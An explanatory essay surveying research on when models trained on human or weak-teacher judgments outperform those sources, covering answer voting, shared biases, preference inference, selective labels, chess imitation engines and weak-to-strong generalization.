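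In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured the effect of voting, or taking a model's most common answer, on two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each model answered 198 hard science questions at least 64 times. Compared with a single random answer, taking the most common of 64 lowered the chance of being right on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because voting can help more on one question than it hurts on another. If the right answer has a probability of 0.1 and isn't the most likely answer, voting lowers the chance of being right by at most 10 percentage points, but if it is the most likely answer at 0.4, voting can raise that chance by up to 60.

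Knowing in advance which questions to vote on would help. Bahuguna tried relying on a few answers when they mostly agreed and taking a full vote otherwise, but this was no more accurate than always taking the full vote. On the questions where the answers agreed most, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right only 28.6% of the time, less often than on the questions where its answers agreed least.

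## Errors that averaging cannot remove

Averaging does not remove a bias that the humans share, and a model can make it worse. If every estimator at the removals firm overestimates how much time a high floor adds to a move, a model trained on their predictions may make that mistake more consistently than they do.

Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured this effect in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. Half the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers classified 66% of new sets correctly, compared with 63% for the people. But it answered "sad" 65% of the time, so the bias grew from 3 percentage points to 15.

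Choosing the most likely answer removes noise but also amplifies the bias. If people are unsure about a set of faces and answer "sad" 53% of the time, a model that does this will answer "sad" every time. Glickman and Sharot checked this with artificial labels. When they switched 3% of the correct labels to "sad", the model's bias was also 3 points. When they used random labels, 53% of them "sad", the model answered "sad" for every set.

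### When judges share their errors

Suppose n judgments each have an error variance of s², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is the sum of the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rs², divided by n²:

s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

As the number of estimators n grows, the variance of their average error falls towards s²r, where s² is the variance of each estimator's noise and r is the correlation between any two estimators' noise. If s² is 36 and r is 0.3, the variance is 17.1 for an average of four estimators, 13.6 for nine and 11.1 for a hundred, and it can't fall below 10.8. If the errors were independent, the variance for nine estimators would be 4.

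When the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, averaging n judges is as accurate as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r at 0.3, even an enormous crowd is equivalent to only about 3.3 independent judges. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores shrinks the random error to 29% of one evaluator's, but it reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. The panel is therefore much more consistent than a single member but almost as biased.

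Shared errors seem to be common. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts on a topic often share misconceptions about it. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) reports experiments in which the average guess was systematically wrong, and concludes that crowds have a reputation for wisdom because people pay attention to their successes.

A model of the estimators isn't bound by the same minimum error as a panel, because it averages over homes as well as people. Suppose a third of the shared variance of 10.8 comes from reactions to recorded facts, such as which floor a home is on, and the rest from unrecorded things, such as messy hallways, that make every estimator pessimistic. A large panel's error still includes all 10.8. The model's includes only the 3.6 from recorded facts, provided that messy hallways are equally common in all kinds of home.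 But the model also loses the private information, which adds 9 to its error in the earlier example, so its mean squared error is 12.6, slightly worse than the panel's.

### Mistake or preference?

Suppose an estimator at a moving company predicts two hours too many for every move. The estimator may be bad at judging time, or may know exactly how long the move will take but prefer finishing early to keeping a customer waiting. The firm should correct the figure if it is a mistake and perhaps leave it alone if it is deliberate, but the firm can't tell which it is from the predictions alone, because they would be the same in both cases.

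A model of the expert only has to predict the figure, so it can be built without answering this question. But the question matters to anyone who wants to build a system that serves people's goals better than their own decisions do. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer goals from behaviour, usually assumes that people choose optimally, or at least choose better options more often than worse ones. Always taking a model's most likely answer relies on a similar assumption, and both assumptions fail when people repeatedly make the same mistake.

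*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. This behaviour fits a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, as most people would conclude, but it also fits one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

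In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that this ambiguity is almost total. They model a person as a reward function, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help.

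Their first theorem is that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. They prove this by choosing a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. So even weekly donations to a charity don't rule out that the donor wants it to fail. Guessing the wrong reward function could have severe consequences, because whatever a system does on a person's behalf, under some possible reward function it falls short by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

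Scientists often resolve this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the planner and the reward function. Every explanation has to contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour, and they show that some absurd explanations add very little to that minimum. In one, the person values nothing and just follows a script. In another, the person values only following the script and does so perfectly.

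Preferring the simplest program also can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If the person wants the opposite of what we think, and also plans in the opposite way, their behaviour is the same and the program that describes them is about the same length. In the paper's example, Alice has a full house at poker, and Bob, who has been playing very confidently, can beat it only if he has four tens. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and have calculated that four tens are unlikely, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has them.

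These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but did not prove, that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is longer than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible explanation would need a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate goals from biases.

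The sensible explanation is complicated, but so are the absurd ones, because each contains a complete script of the person's behaviour. If goals and flawed planning produce that behaviour, describing them may be the shortest way to write the script. The sensible explanation would then be slightly shorter than the absurd ones. But the opposite reward function would still be at most slightly longer than the true one, and such a small difference in length is a poor basis for deciding what someone wants.

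### Assumptions that help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about people that don't come from watching them. People evidently make such assumptions all the time, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

One assumption Shah and colleagues tested is that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough by itself, because someone with opposite goals and opposite planning would behave identically in every task. The researchers therefore added either the assumption that people plan fairly well or information about what they wanted in some of the tasks. They simulated people who moved around small grids looking for rewards, and gave most of these people a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. A program then inferred the rewards from their movements, and the researchers measured how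 much of the available reward someone could collect by relying on its inferences.

| What the program assumed or knew | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Same planning in every task, nothing more | 3% |
| People plan perfectly | 67% |
| People's only flaw is random error | 80% |
| Same planning in every task, and fairly good | 86% |
| Same planning in every task, with some goals known | 90% |

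The last two methods learned the person's biases from the data, which required a neural network that could only plan approximately. When the simulated people made no random errors, an exact planner that ignored their biases did better than either method. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend combining learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

A known bias can make someone's goals easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole no matter which of two rewards is larger, so an observer can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist risks falling into the hole to get the larger reward, which reveals the preference.

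### Biased decisions and biased samples

Outcomes are often available only for the cases that people selected, a problem known as selective labels, so a model trained on outcomes instead of decisions can still be affected by people's mistakes. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) studied selection by people who are biased against a group, meaning they hold it to a different standard. They found that a model trained on the decisions inherits the bias, while a model trained on the outcomes can reverse it.

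The main example is police searches. Suppose that, among pedestrians from one group with the same recorded facts, a third seem calm, a third nervous and a third furtive, and that their chances of carrying contraband are 10%, 30% and 50% respectively. The true average is 30%. Officers see this behavior, but nobody records it. Unbiased officers search anyone with a chance of at least 40%, while officers biased against the group use a lower threshold. The table shows what three models would predict for this group.

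| Officers' threshold | Trained on whether officers searched | Trained on what searches found | Trained on all stops, counting unsearched people as carrying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (unbiased) | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| 20% (biased) | 67% | 40% | 27% |
| 0% (search everyone) | 100% | 30% | 30% |

As the officers become more biased, the model trained on their decisions predicts more searches, while the model trained on what searches found predicts lower risk. Unbiased officers search only furtive people, so the second model overestimates the risk for everyone else. Biased officers also search people who seem nervous or calm, which brings that model's estimate closer to the true risk.

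Suppose officers apply the unbiased threshold of 40% to another, otherwise identical group. The model trained on search results predicts a risk of 40% for the group officers are biased against and 50% for the other. If the police then search everyone with a predicted risk of at least 45%, they will search all of the favoured group and none of the disfavoured one. The third model inherits the bias even though it uses search results, because it counts everyone officers did not search as innocent.

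The reversal also occurs when bias leads to fewer labels. Suppose job applicants with the same CV have a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of doing well, in equal numbers, and the manager can tell each applicant's chance from an interview. If the manager hires people with a chance of at least 40%, those hired do well 65% of the time. If the manager requires at least 60% from one group, those hired from it do well 80% of the time, and a model trained on the performance of the people hired will favour that group. Here the bias makes the model's estimate for the group less accurate, since the true average is 50%.

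The reversal depends on the decision-maker having useful private information. If the officers knew nothing beyond the recorded facts, a lower threshold wouldn't change the model's prediction for people with the same facts. The outcomes must also be accurate, which they wouldn't be if officers planted evidence. And the model's inputs must include each person's group or facts from which it can be inferred, because otherwise the effect can go either way. Rambachan and Roth prove that the reversal can still occur when the officers' judgments contain random errors. Such errors may also help the model by providing the accidental experiments that Cowgill describes.

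Rambachan and Roth illustrated the result with New York City police records from 2008 to 2013. They treated officers' stated reasons for each stop as private information and created artificial datasets by discarding some of the searches, as if officers had a lower threshold for searching African Americans than white people. As they increased this bias, the model trained on search results placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while the model trained on decisions placed more there. The mechanism can therefore work with realistic data, but because the bias was simulated, the exercise doesn't show which way a model trained on the original records would be biased.

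### Telling bias from noise

If the removals firm records how long each move takes, it can find out whether its estimators are consistently wrong about high floors. It still won't know whether an estimator who always predicts two hours too many is mistaken or cautious. It could offer a bonus for accuracy and see whether the extra two hours disappear, though this assumes the estimator wants the bonus.

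Comparing outcomes can also mislead when groups differ in their mix of cases. A common test for discrimination, proposed by the economist Gary Becker, checks whether people selected from one group do better afterwards than people selected from another, which would suggest that the first group faced a higher bar. But suppose a college admits everyone with at least a 60% chance of graduating. In one town, half the applicants have a 65% chance and half have a 95% chance. In another, half have a 65% chance and half have a 75% chance. The admitted students will graduate at rates of 80% and 70%, even though the college used the same bar for both towns. Arbuzov shows that noisy scores can create a gap in outcomes even among applicants exactly at the bar, if the groups differ in average quality.

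Randomly assigning cases makes it possible to compare decision-makers without knowing the outcomes. If the firm assigns homes to estimators at random and, over many homes, one predicts two hours more on average than another, the difference must come from the estimators. This comparison doesn't show which estimator is right, and it can't detect a bias that they all share.

Repeated judgments of the same case measure inconsistency more directly. In 2014 and again in 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. Arbuzov reports that both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Some of this disagreement was noise and some came from lasting differences in taste. The conference could separate the two by having the same reviewers score the papers again. But if both committees undervalued the same kind of paper, both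 would reject it, and repeating the reviews would not expose the mistake.

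## Models trained on human games

Games are the clearest test of whether a model can beat the people it copies, because wins and losses measure strength directly, without anyone having to judge individual moves. A player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is unexpected. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to average about 0.75 per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

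In chess, unlike in most other fields, players have no private information that a model lacks, because everything that matters is on the board. So in principle, a good enough model should outplay the players it was trained on. Models of weak players do, but models of strong players usually play worse than those players.

### Maia

Maia, released in 2020, is a set of nine neural networks that predict human moves on Lichess, a free chess website. Each network learned from games between players in one rating band. Maia 1100, for example, learned from players rated 1100 to 1199, and Maia 1900 from players rated 1900 to 1999. The aim was to build an opponent and teaching aid that plays like a person, not to build a strong player.

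In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report that every version of Maia plays above the rating range of the players it was trained on. They say that facing Maia 1100 is like facing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Maia 1100 still blunders often, as one would expect if many of those players make the same mistakes.

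In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) drew a less favourable conclusion from the Lichess ratings of three of the networks. The weakest did seem to outperform the players it imitated. But ratings rose much less from one network to the next than they did among the players, and Maia 1900 seemed clearly weaker than the average player in its band. The exception was bullet chess. Its players have so little time that they must rely on intuition, so this result suggests that Maia copies intuition better than calculation.

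### The ChessFormer experiment

Unlike Maia's developers, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues set out to test whether a model could outperform the best player it learned from. They started with about a billion Lichess games played between January and October 2023. They trained one model on players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. The models, called ChessFormers, are transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, and have 50 million adjustable parameters. They learned to predict the next character in games written as text, and were given no representation of the board or statement of the rules. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

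Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, 100 at each of three difficulty levels. To put the results on the Lichess scale, the researchers also had Stockfish play several hundred games against Maia, which gave the three levels ratings of about 1550, 1840 and 2140.

At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most likely move, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500. A player rated 1450 would score about 93% of the points against a player rated 1000, so the model capped at 1000 was far stronger than anyone it had learned from. The uncertainty in Stockfish's ratings, about 45 points at the lower two levels, is far too small to explain that model's gain, although it matters more for the model capped at 1300. As the theory predicts, neither model exceeded its cap when it chose moves at temperature 1.

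The model trained on games by players rated up to a cap of 1500 did not exceed that cap at any temperature. Exceeding the cap is a demanding standard because the training data also included games by weaker players, so the model could have fallen short of 1500 and still comfortably beaten the average player it was trained on.

To find where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games that the model capped at 1000 had played against the easiest of the three Stockfish levels. For each move the model made at the low temperature, they drew 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, from 37.8% to about 40%. Most of the improvement came from relatively few positions, some with gains of more than 5 points.

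This would be expected if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally make a disastrous one that few others would make. The model still chose Stockfish's top move only 30% of the time, up from 23% at temperature 1, so it was mostly avoiding bad moves rather than finding the best ones.

### Allie

The ChessFormers played only against a program. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested a model called Allie against people on Lichess. Four versions of Allie, along with Maia, played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. Allie has 355 million parameters and learned from 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes. Unlike the ChessFormers, it learned from players of all strengths. It takes both players' ratings as input, so it can imitate either a beginner or an expert.

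The researchers turned each version's results into a performance rating, which is the average rating of its opponents plus or minus an amount that depends on its score. A score of 50% adds nothing, and a score of 75% adds 193 points.

| System | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the version closest to the opponent's rating | 1251 | 2138 |
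| Allie imitating the opponent's level, at temperature 1 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie imitating 2500-rated players, always playing the most likely move | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie imitating the opponent's level, with a fixed amount of search | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie imitating the opponent's level, with more search where people think longer | 1196 | 2528 |

At temperature 1, Allie performed almost exactly like the 1100-rated players it was imitating. But when it imitated 2500-rated players, who are in the top 0.4% on Lichess, it played 364 points below them. An exact copy would match the players' average results, so a shortfall this large means that Allie did not copy the stronger players exactly.

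Always playing the most likely move raised the performance against 2500-rated players to 2260, still well below their own rating. With the same settings, the system performed at only 1799 against 1100-rated players. It took nearly every point from them, and a nearly perfect score is a poor measure of how much stronger the winner is. The figures are therefore best compared within a column. For the same reason, Maia's 2138 against very strong opponents is weak evidence that Maia 1900 outplays the people it learned from.

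Adding search closed the rest of the gap. Allie's search tries out sequences of plausible moves, evaluates the positions they lead to, and favours the moves with the best prospects. With 50 such trials per move, Allie performed at 2318 against the strongest players. The most successful version averaged the same number of trials but used more where it predicted that a person would think for longer, and it performed at 2528.

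If the games had been spread evenly over the five systems and the range of opponents, each figure would be based on fewer than 200 games and have a margin of error of at least 50 points. The benefit of adaptive search is large enough to be clear despite this error, but the gain from always playing the most likely move is less certain.

Allie with search is no longer purely a model of the expert's decisions, because it evaluates positions by predicting who will win. It learned to make this prediction from the results of its training games, which were all played by humans.

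### Why the advantage runs out

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that stronger players' choices are not diverse enough for averaging to help. In their view, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, so removing the mistakes produces 1500-rated play, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way.

To test this, they sampled a million games from each dataset and measured how varied the players' choices were in positions that had occurred more than 100 times. They had predicted that the variety would fall as the rating cap rose, and it did. This is limited support, since there were only three datasets and the measure had to leave out most of the middle of the game. A test that varied the diversity of the players while holding their strength constant would be more convincing.

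A lack of diversity among demonstrators could explain why a model doesn't surpass strong players, but Allie is weaker than them, which must have some other cause. If the demonstrators all agreed on every move, a perfect copy would play the same moves and be exactly as strong as they are.

The more likely cause is that strong players look ahead and the models do not. Suppose that in a certain kind of position, recapturing a piece is right nine times out of ten but loses to a hidden trap the tenth time. A strong player works through the consequences and avoids the trap. A model that cannot tell the tenth case from the other nine will recapture every time, a mistake that the players it learned from do not make.

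Calculation then acts like private information. The trap is visible on the board, but the model can't calculate it, so it averages over positions that only look alike. Weak players make many random errors and calculate little, so a model trained on their games gains more from removing the errors than it loses by missing the calculation. With strong players the loss is larger than the gain, which would explain why the models' advantage shrinks and then disappears as ratings rise.

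The human opponents' experience fits this explanation. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues found that the versions of Allie without search lost pieces in ways that strong players do not. A 2038-rated opponent complained that Allie's loss of a piece "seemed to come out of nowhere".

Jacob and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They added search to three of the Maia networks and measured how often each one's first choice matched the move a person had played. With the best search setting for each, the match rate rose from 51.1% to 51.3% for 1100-rated players, from 52.4% to 52.9% for 1500-rated players and from 53.2% to 54.3% for 1900-rated players. Looking ahead therefore improved the predictions, especially for stronger players. It also made the models play much better. At some settings, the version with search won more than 90% of its games against the version without it while still predicting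 people's moves better.

*CHSM8* (Badanin 2026) reports matches that count against another possible explanation, that the ChessFormers were too small. CHSM8 is a larger model trained on about a billion games between players rated at least 1800. In 200 games against each opponent, it outperformed the ChessFormer capped at 1500 by 363 rating points, but Chess-GPT by only 166. Chess-GPT is the same size as the ChessFormer and also reads games as text, but it was trained on games without a cap on player ratings. A model of this size can evidently play about 200 points better when it learns from stronger players.

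A network can also play well without searching during a game. Badanin cites a transformer with 270 million parameters that reaches a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 this way. It learned from Stockfish's evaluations of possible moves, which already contain the results of looking ahead. Human games are probably a much less efficient way to learn the same thing, because they show only the moves players chose, not the traps they saw and avoided.

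Maia-3, a 2026 successor to Maia, suggests that better networks can recover some of this from human games. Its design, *Chessformer*, is unrelated to the similarly named ChessFormer models. *Chessformer* reports that Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of people's moves without search, compared with 55.7% for Allie without search and 55.9% with it. For very strong players, the improvement over earlier models without search is as much as 5 percentage points. Enlarging the network also improves predictions several times more for strong players than for weak ones. Strong players' moves therefore seem to follow patterns that a better model can still learn. These results also weaken the Allie paper's claim that search is crucial for predicting experts' moves.

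### Copying the best players

A model held back only by noise should play better if it copies a grandmaster, who makes far fewer mistakes than a club player. Badanin tried this with 14 of the best players in history, including Garry Kasparov and Hikaru Nakamura. He first trained CHSM8 further on games by players rated at least 2200. This version was rated 1890 on a scale set by Stockfish, a rating that can't be compared with Lichess ratings. It would score about 35% of the points against a version of Stockfish limited to 2000. He then made 14 copies and trained each on one player's moves.

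No copy's rating moved more than 40 points from 1890. The copy of Nakamura, one of the world's best players, changed the most. It predicted 57% of his moves, up from 54%, but its rating fell to 1850. A single player's few thousand games may be too few to learn from, but the result also fits the idea that the model learns a grandmaster's habits more easily than the calculation behind them.

Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, found a small benefit from imitating grandmasters, though the resulting models were still weak. They further trained ten copies of Chess-GPT, each on the games of one leading grandmaster. The grandmasters had an average rating of about 2,800. Against Stockfish's lowest level, Chess-GPT took 54% of the points and the copies took between 58% and 66%. The models did poorly partly because they lost any game in which they attempted an illegal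 move, which happened in roughly 13% to 22% of games. When restricted to legal moves, the five best copies took about 77% of the points. Any of the grandmasters would presumably have won almost every game.

The researchers then combined the five best copies into one model, with a component that sets the weight of each copy at each step. This model scored about 69% of the points, more than the best single copy. It was strongest when it used two copies at a time and became weaker as it used more. It also outperformed similar combinations whose parts were each trained on a random mixture of the grandmasters' games. The improvement therefore seems to come from choosing between different players' styles according to the position, rather than from averaging away their mistakes.

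### Go and StarCraft

Jacob and colleagues note that Go models trained only to imitate the games of top experts and masters had not risen above a middling expert level on online servers. They trained their own network on about 73,000 professional games. As in chess, adding search made the network both stronger and more like human players, raising the share of professionals' moves it predicted from 57.8% to 58.5%.

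The best-known game-playing systems that started from human games are AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (Kuboki, Ogawa et al., 2025) lists both among the programs that have surpassed top human professionals. Both first learned to imitate human play and then improved through reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for winning, so their victories are not evidence that a model trained only by imitation can beat the people it imitates.

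The Go program KataGo has a separate network that only imitates people. It predicts the next move from the position, both players' ranks and the date of the game. Kuboki and colleagues used it to estimate players' ranks from their games. To distinguish 9-dan players, the top rank, from 8-dan players, they found the predicted probability that a much weaker 1-dan player would choose the same moves more useful than the probability that a 7-dan player would. The network may miss some of the differences between neighboring strong ranks when it imitates them, although those differences may also be very small. *Matilda* (2026) combines the same network, unchanged, with an engine's search.

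### Strong moves from a model set to play weakly

A model that imitates weak players may contain the knowledge needed for much better play. Maia-2 is a single network that replaced the nine original Maias and has eleven rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the network has less information about a position when it imitates a beginner, or has the same information and uses it differently.

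First, they trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every player rating Maia-2 was set to imitate. So when Maia-2 imitates a beginner who overlooks a threat, its network still represents the threat.

They then collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake at its lowest setting and the best move at its highest. They retrained only the network's last layer, which turns its internal activity into a choice of move and contains about 8% of its parameters. On new positions of this kind, the retrained model chose the best move 82.8% of the time at settings below 1200, up from 14.4%. Even when they trained the layer using only the network's activity at the highest setting, the model chose the best move 80.0% of the time at the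 lowest settings.

These figures do not show that Maia-2 became a much stronger player overall, because the researchers chose positions that it got wrong at low settings and right at high ones. They also trained a separate layer for each of 71 concepts. On positions involving other concepts, these layers did worse than the original network at all but the lowest settings.

Lowering the temperature could not have produced the same improvement, because the mistake was the network's most likely move even at the lowest setting. Retraining worked because it supplied the best move as the label. Maia-2 had also learned from players of all levels, so the knowledge the researchers recovered may have come from the stronger ones. The ChessFormer trained only on players rated up to 1000 is better evidence that a model can surpass everyone it copied, because it had no strong players to learn from.

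## Training experiments with simulated experts and weak teachers

With artificial teachers, researchers can choose what each teacher knows, what it gets wrong, and whether the teachers all make the same mistakes. They can then vary those mistakes to see which ones the model removes. Chess records can show whether a model outplays the people it copied, but researchers can't change the mistakes those people made.

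### Cancelling, selecting and combining

Abreu and colleagues built a fictional world from a network of facts based on Wikidata, an online database. They replaced the names with invented ones so that no language model could already know the answers. Each fact links two things, as in "The capital of Velmora is Tarn". The researchers gave each simulated expert its own version of the network, with some facts right and others containing a wrong item of the same type, such as a different city. They generated paragraphs from each expert's version, trained a language model on them, and tested how many of the true facts it could complete.

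One experiment tested whether independent mistakes cancel out by training GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs from 100 simulated experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts. When the model always gave its most likely answer, it was right more than 80% of the time. When it sampled its answers at temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

The number of experts matters because each expert always repeats its own mistakes. Among 100 experts, about 20 name the right city, while the wrong answers are spread across many others. With only five experts, the right answer would win about a third of the time, even if no two experts shared a wrong answer. If 100 experts had identical beliefs, they would be no more useful than one.

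Mistakes that people share don't cancel out, but a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, as the lawyer and the cryptographer did in the earlier example. To study this, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 topics, made each expert more accurate on some topics than others, and varied how closely the experts kept to what they knew. With enough experts, the model was nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

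The model's accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about topics they didn't know. If an expert knows 50 topics perfectly and nothing about the other 4,950, writing about even a fifth of the facts in the unfamiliar topics makes about 95% of the expert's statements false. The experiment doesn't show what happens when most experts share a misconception, because the researchers still generated each expert's mistakes separately. Some of the model's success therefore probably came from errors cancelling out, as before. The model also can't outperform the experts this way if they all know the same topics, because none of them can supply correct facts about the rest.

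No single expert could answer the hardest questions. For example, one expert might know that a singer was born in Tarn and another might know who the mayor of Tarn is, but neither could name the mayor of the singer's birthplace. The researchers trained a larger, billion-parameter model on the individual facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that each fell within one expert's field. It answered 34% of the two-step questions that crossed fields correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing shortcuts.

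The model could recall nearly all the individual facts, so its difficulty was in combining them. Rewording the training paragraphs in various ways raised its accuracy only to 37%, but letting it write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. Once the model has written "Tarn", it only has to recall who the mayor is, a fact some expert had supplied. Experts who are too alike are a problem here too, because they have little knowledge to combine. The model also improved steadily with more two-step examples, but experts with narrow fields can supply only a limited number.

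### Random and systematic wrong labels

Researchers had already shown with images that a model can learn from data in which most labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one in a standard set of handwritten digits. Their networks still classified more than 90% of new digits correctly. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, the right digit gets about 11 of every 101 labels and each wrong digit gets about 10, so the right label is still the most common. Detecting such a small lead takes a lot of data, and the researchers needed larger datasets as they added more random labels.

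*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. With K possible answers and wrong labels spread evenly among them, suitable networks approach the best achievable accuracy as the data grow, as long as fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong. For ten digits the limit is 90%, just above the roughly 89% of labels that are wrong in the example above.

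Models tolerate far fewer wrong labels if the errors are concentrated on one wrong answer. Rolnick and colleagues found that networks also performed well when wrong labels favoured easily confused categories, but this can work only while the right label remains more common than any wrong one. Errors do even more harm if they depend on recognisable features of the case. If annotators misread only sevens with a bar through the stem, wrong labels might be rare overall, but a flexible model would learn to misread barred sevens too.

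### Weak-to-strong generalization

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI found that a large language model trained on a smaller model's answers usually outperforms the smaller model, even though the smaller model makes systematic mistakes that the larger one might be expected to learn. They used small models as a stand-in for people to study whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

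They first trained the small model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model, the student, on those labels. Both models had already been through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Finally, they trained a copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do with good labels, which they called its ceiling. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

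(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student at 60% would have recovered none of it.

| Task | Share recovered by training on the teacher's labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
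| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, up to 40% or more when the models were closer in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot replies people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations |

The confidence method had the largest effect. It adds a term to the training objective that rewards the student for keeping its own confident answers, even when the teacher disagrees. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With small students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. EleutherAI, a research group, later tried several ways to improve on ordinary training, and only a version of the confidence method showed possible signs of helping consistently.

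### Why this is more than averaging

Too much data can make the student worse in weak-to-strong training, whereas more data helps when the improvement comes from averaging out noise. Burns and colleagues point out that a student trained in the ordinary way on unlimited labels should end up copying its teacher exactly, recovering none of the gap. In their experiments, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had finished one pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

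The student outperforms its teacher because pretraining has already given it much of the ability it needs, and the labels mainly specify the task. Suppose a teacher labels film reviews by counting words such as "good" and "bad", and so gets "not good at all" wrong. If the student can already tell praise from criticism, that distinction will match most of the labels. The student learns to use it first because this is easier than learning the teacher's counting rule. With enough further training, it may learn the counting rule as well.

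Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, although their greater capacity should make them better at copying. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on correct answers to predict them from the student's internal activity. The classifier was right 72% of the time before the student was trained on the teacher's labels and 78% afterwards. Training the whole student on correct answers gave 82%. Training on the flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to find inside the network, even though the student still repeated some of the teacher's mistakes.

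A student model can outperform a weak teacher even if its earlier knowledge doesn't come from human answers. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for a model that had been pretrained on images without any labels, and the student still did much better than AlexNet. Human answers could therefore not be the only explanation when language models outperform weak teachers, although their pretraining text includes people discussing many of the same tasks. Human teachers may pose a harder problem, because a model pretrained on human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes, and so may learn to copy them more easily than it copies those of a small model.

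In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how much pretraining a student needs to outperform its teacher. They took 154 snapshots of one language model and 317 of another from different stages of pretraining, and trained each on labels from a smaller model. The tasks were to judge which of two replies was more helpful or less harmful. The earliest snapshots, roughly the first 15 for one of the models, did not beat the teacher. Later ones beat it, but their accuracy eventually levelled off. The researchers trained only a final layer on top of each snapshot, so the student could not learn new features and was especially dependent on pretraining.

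### Explanations from theory

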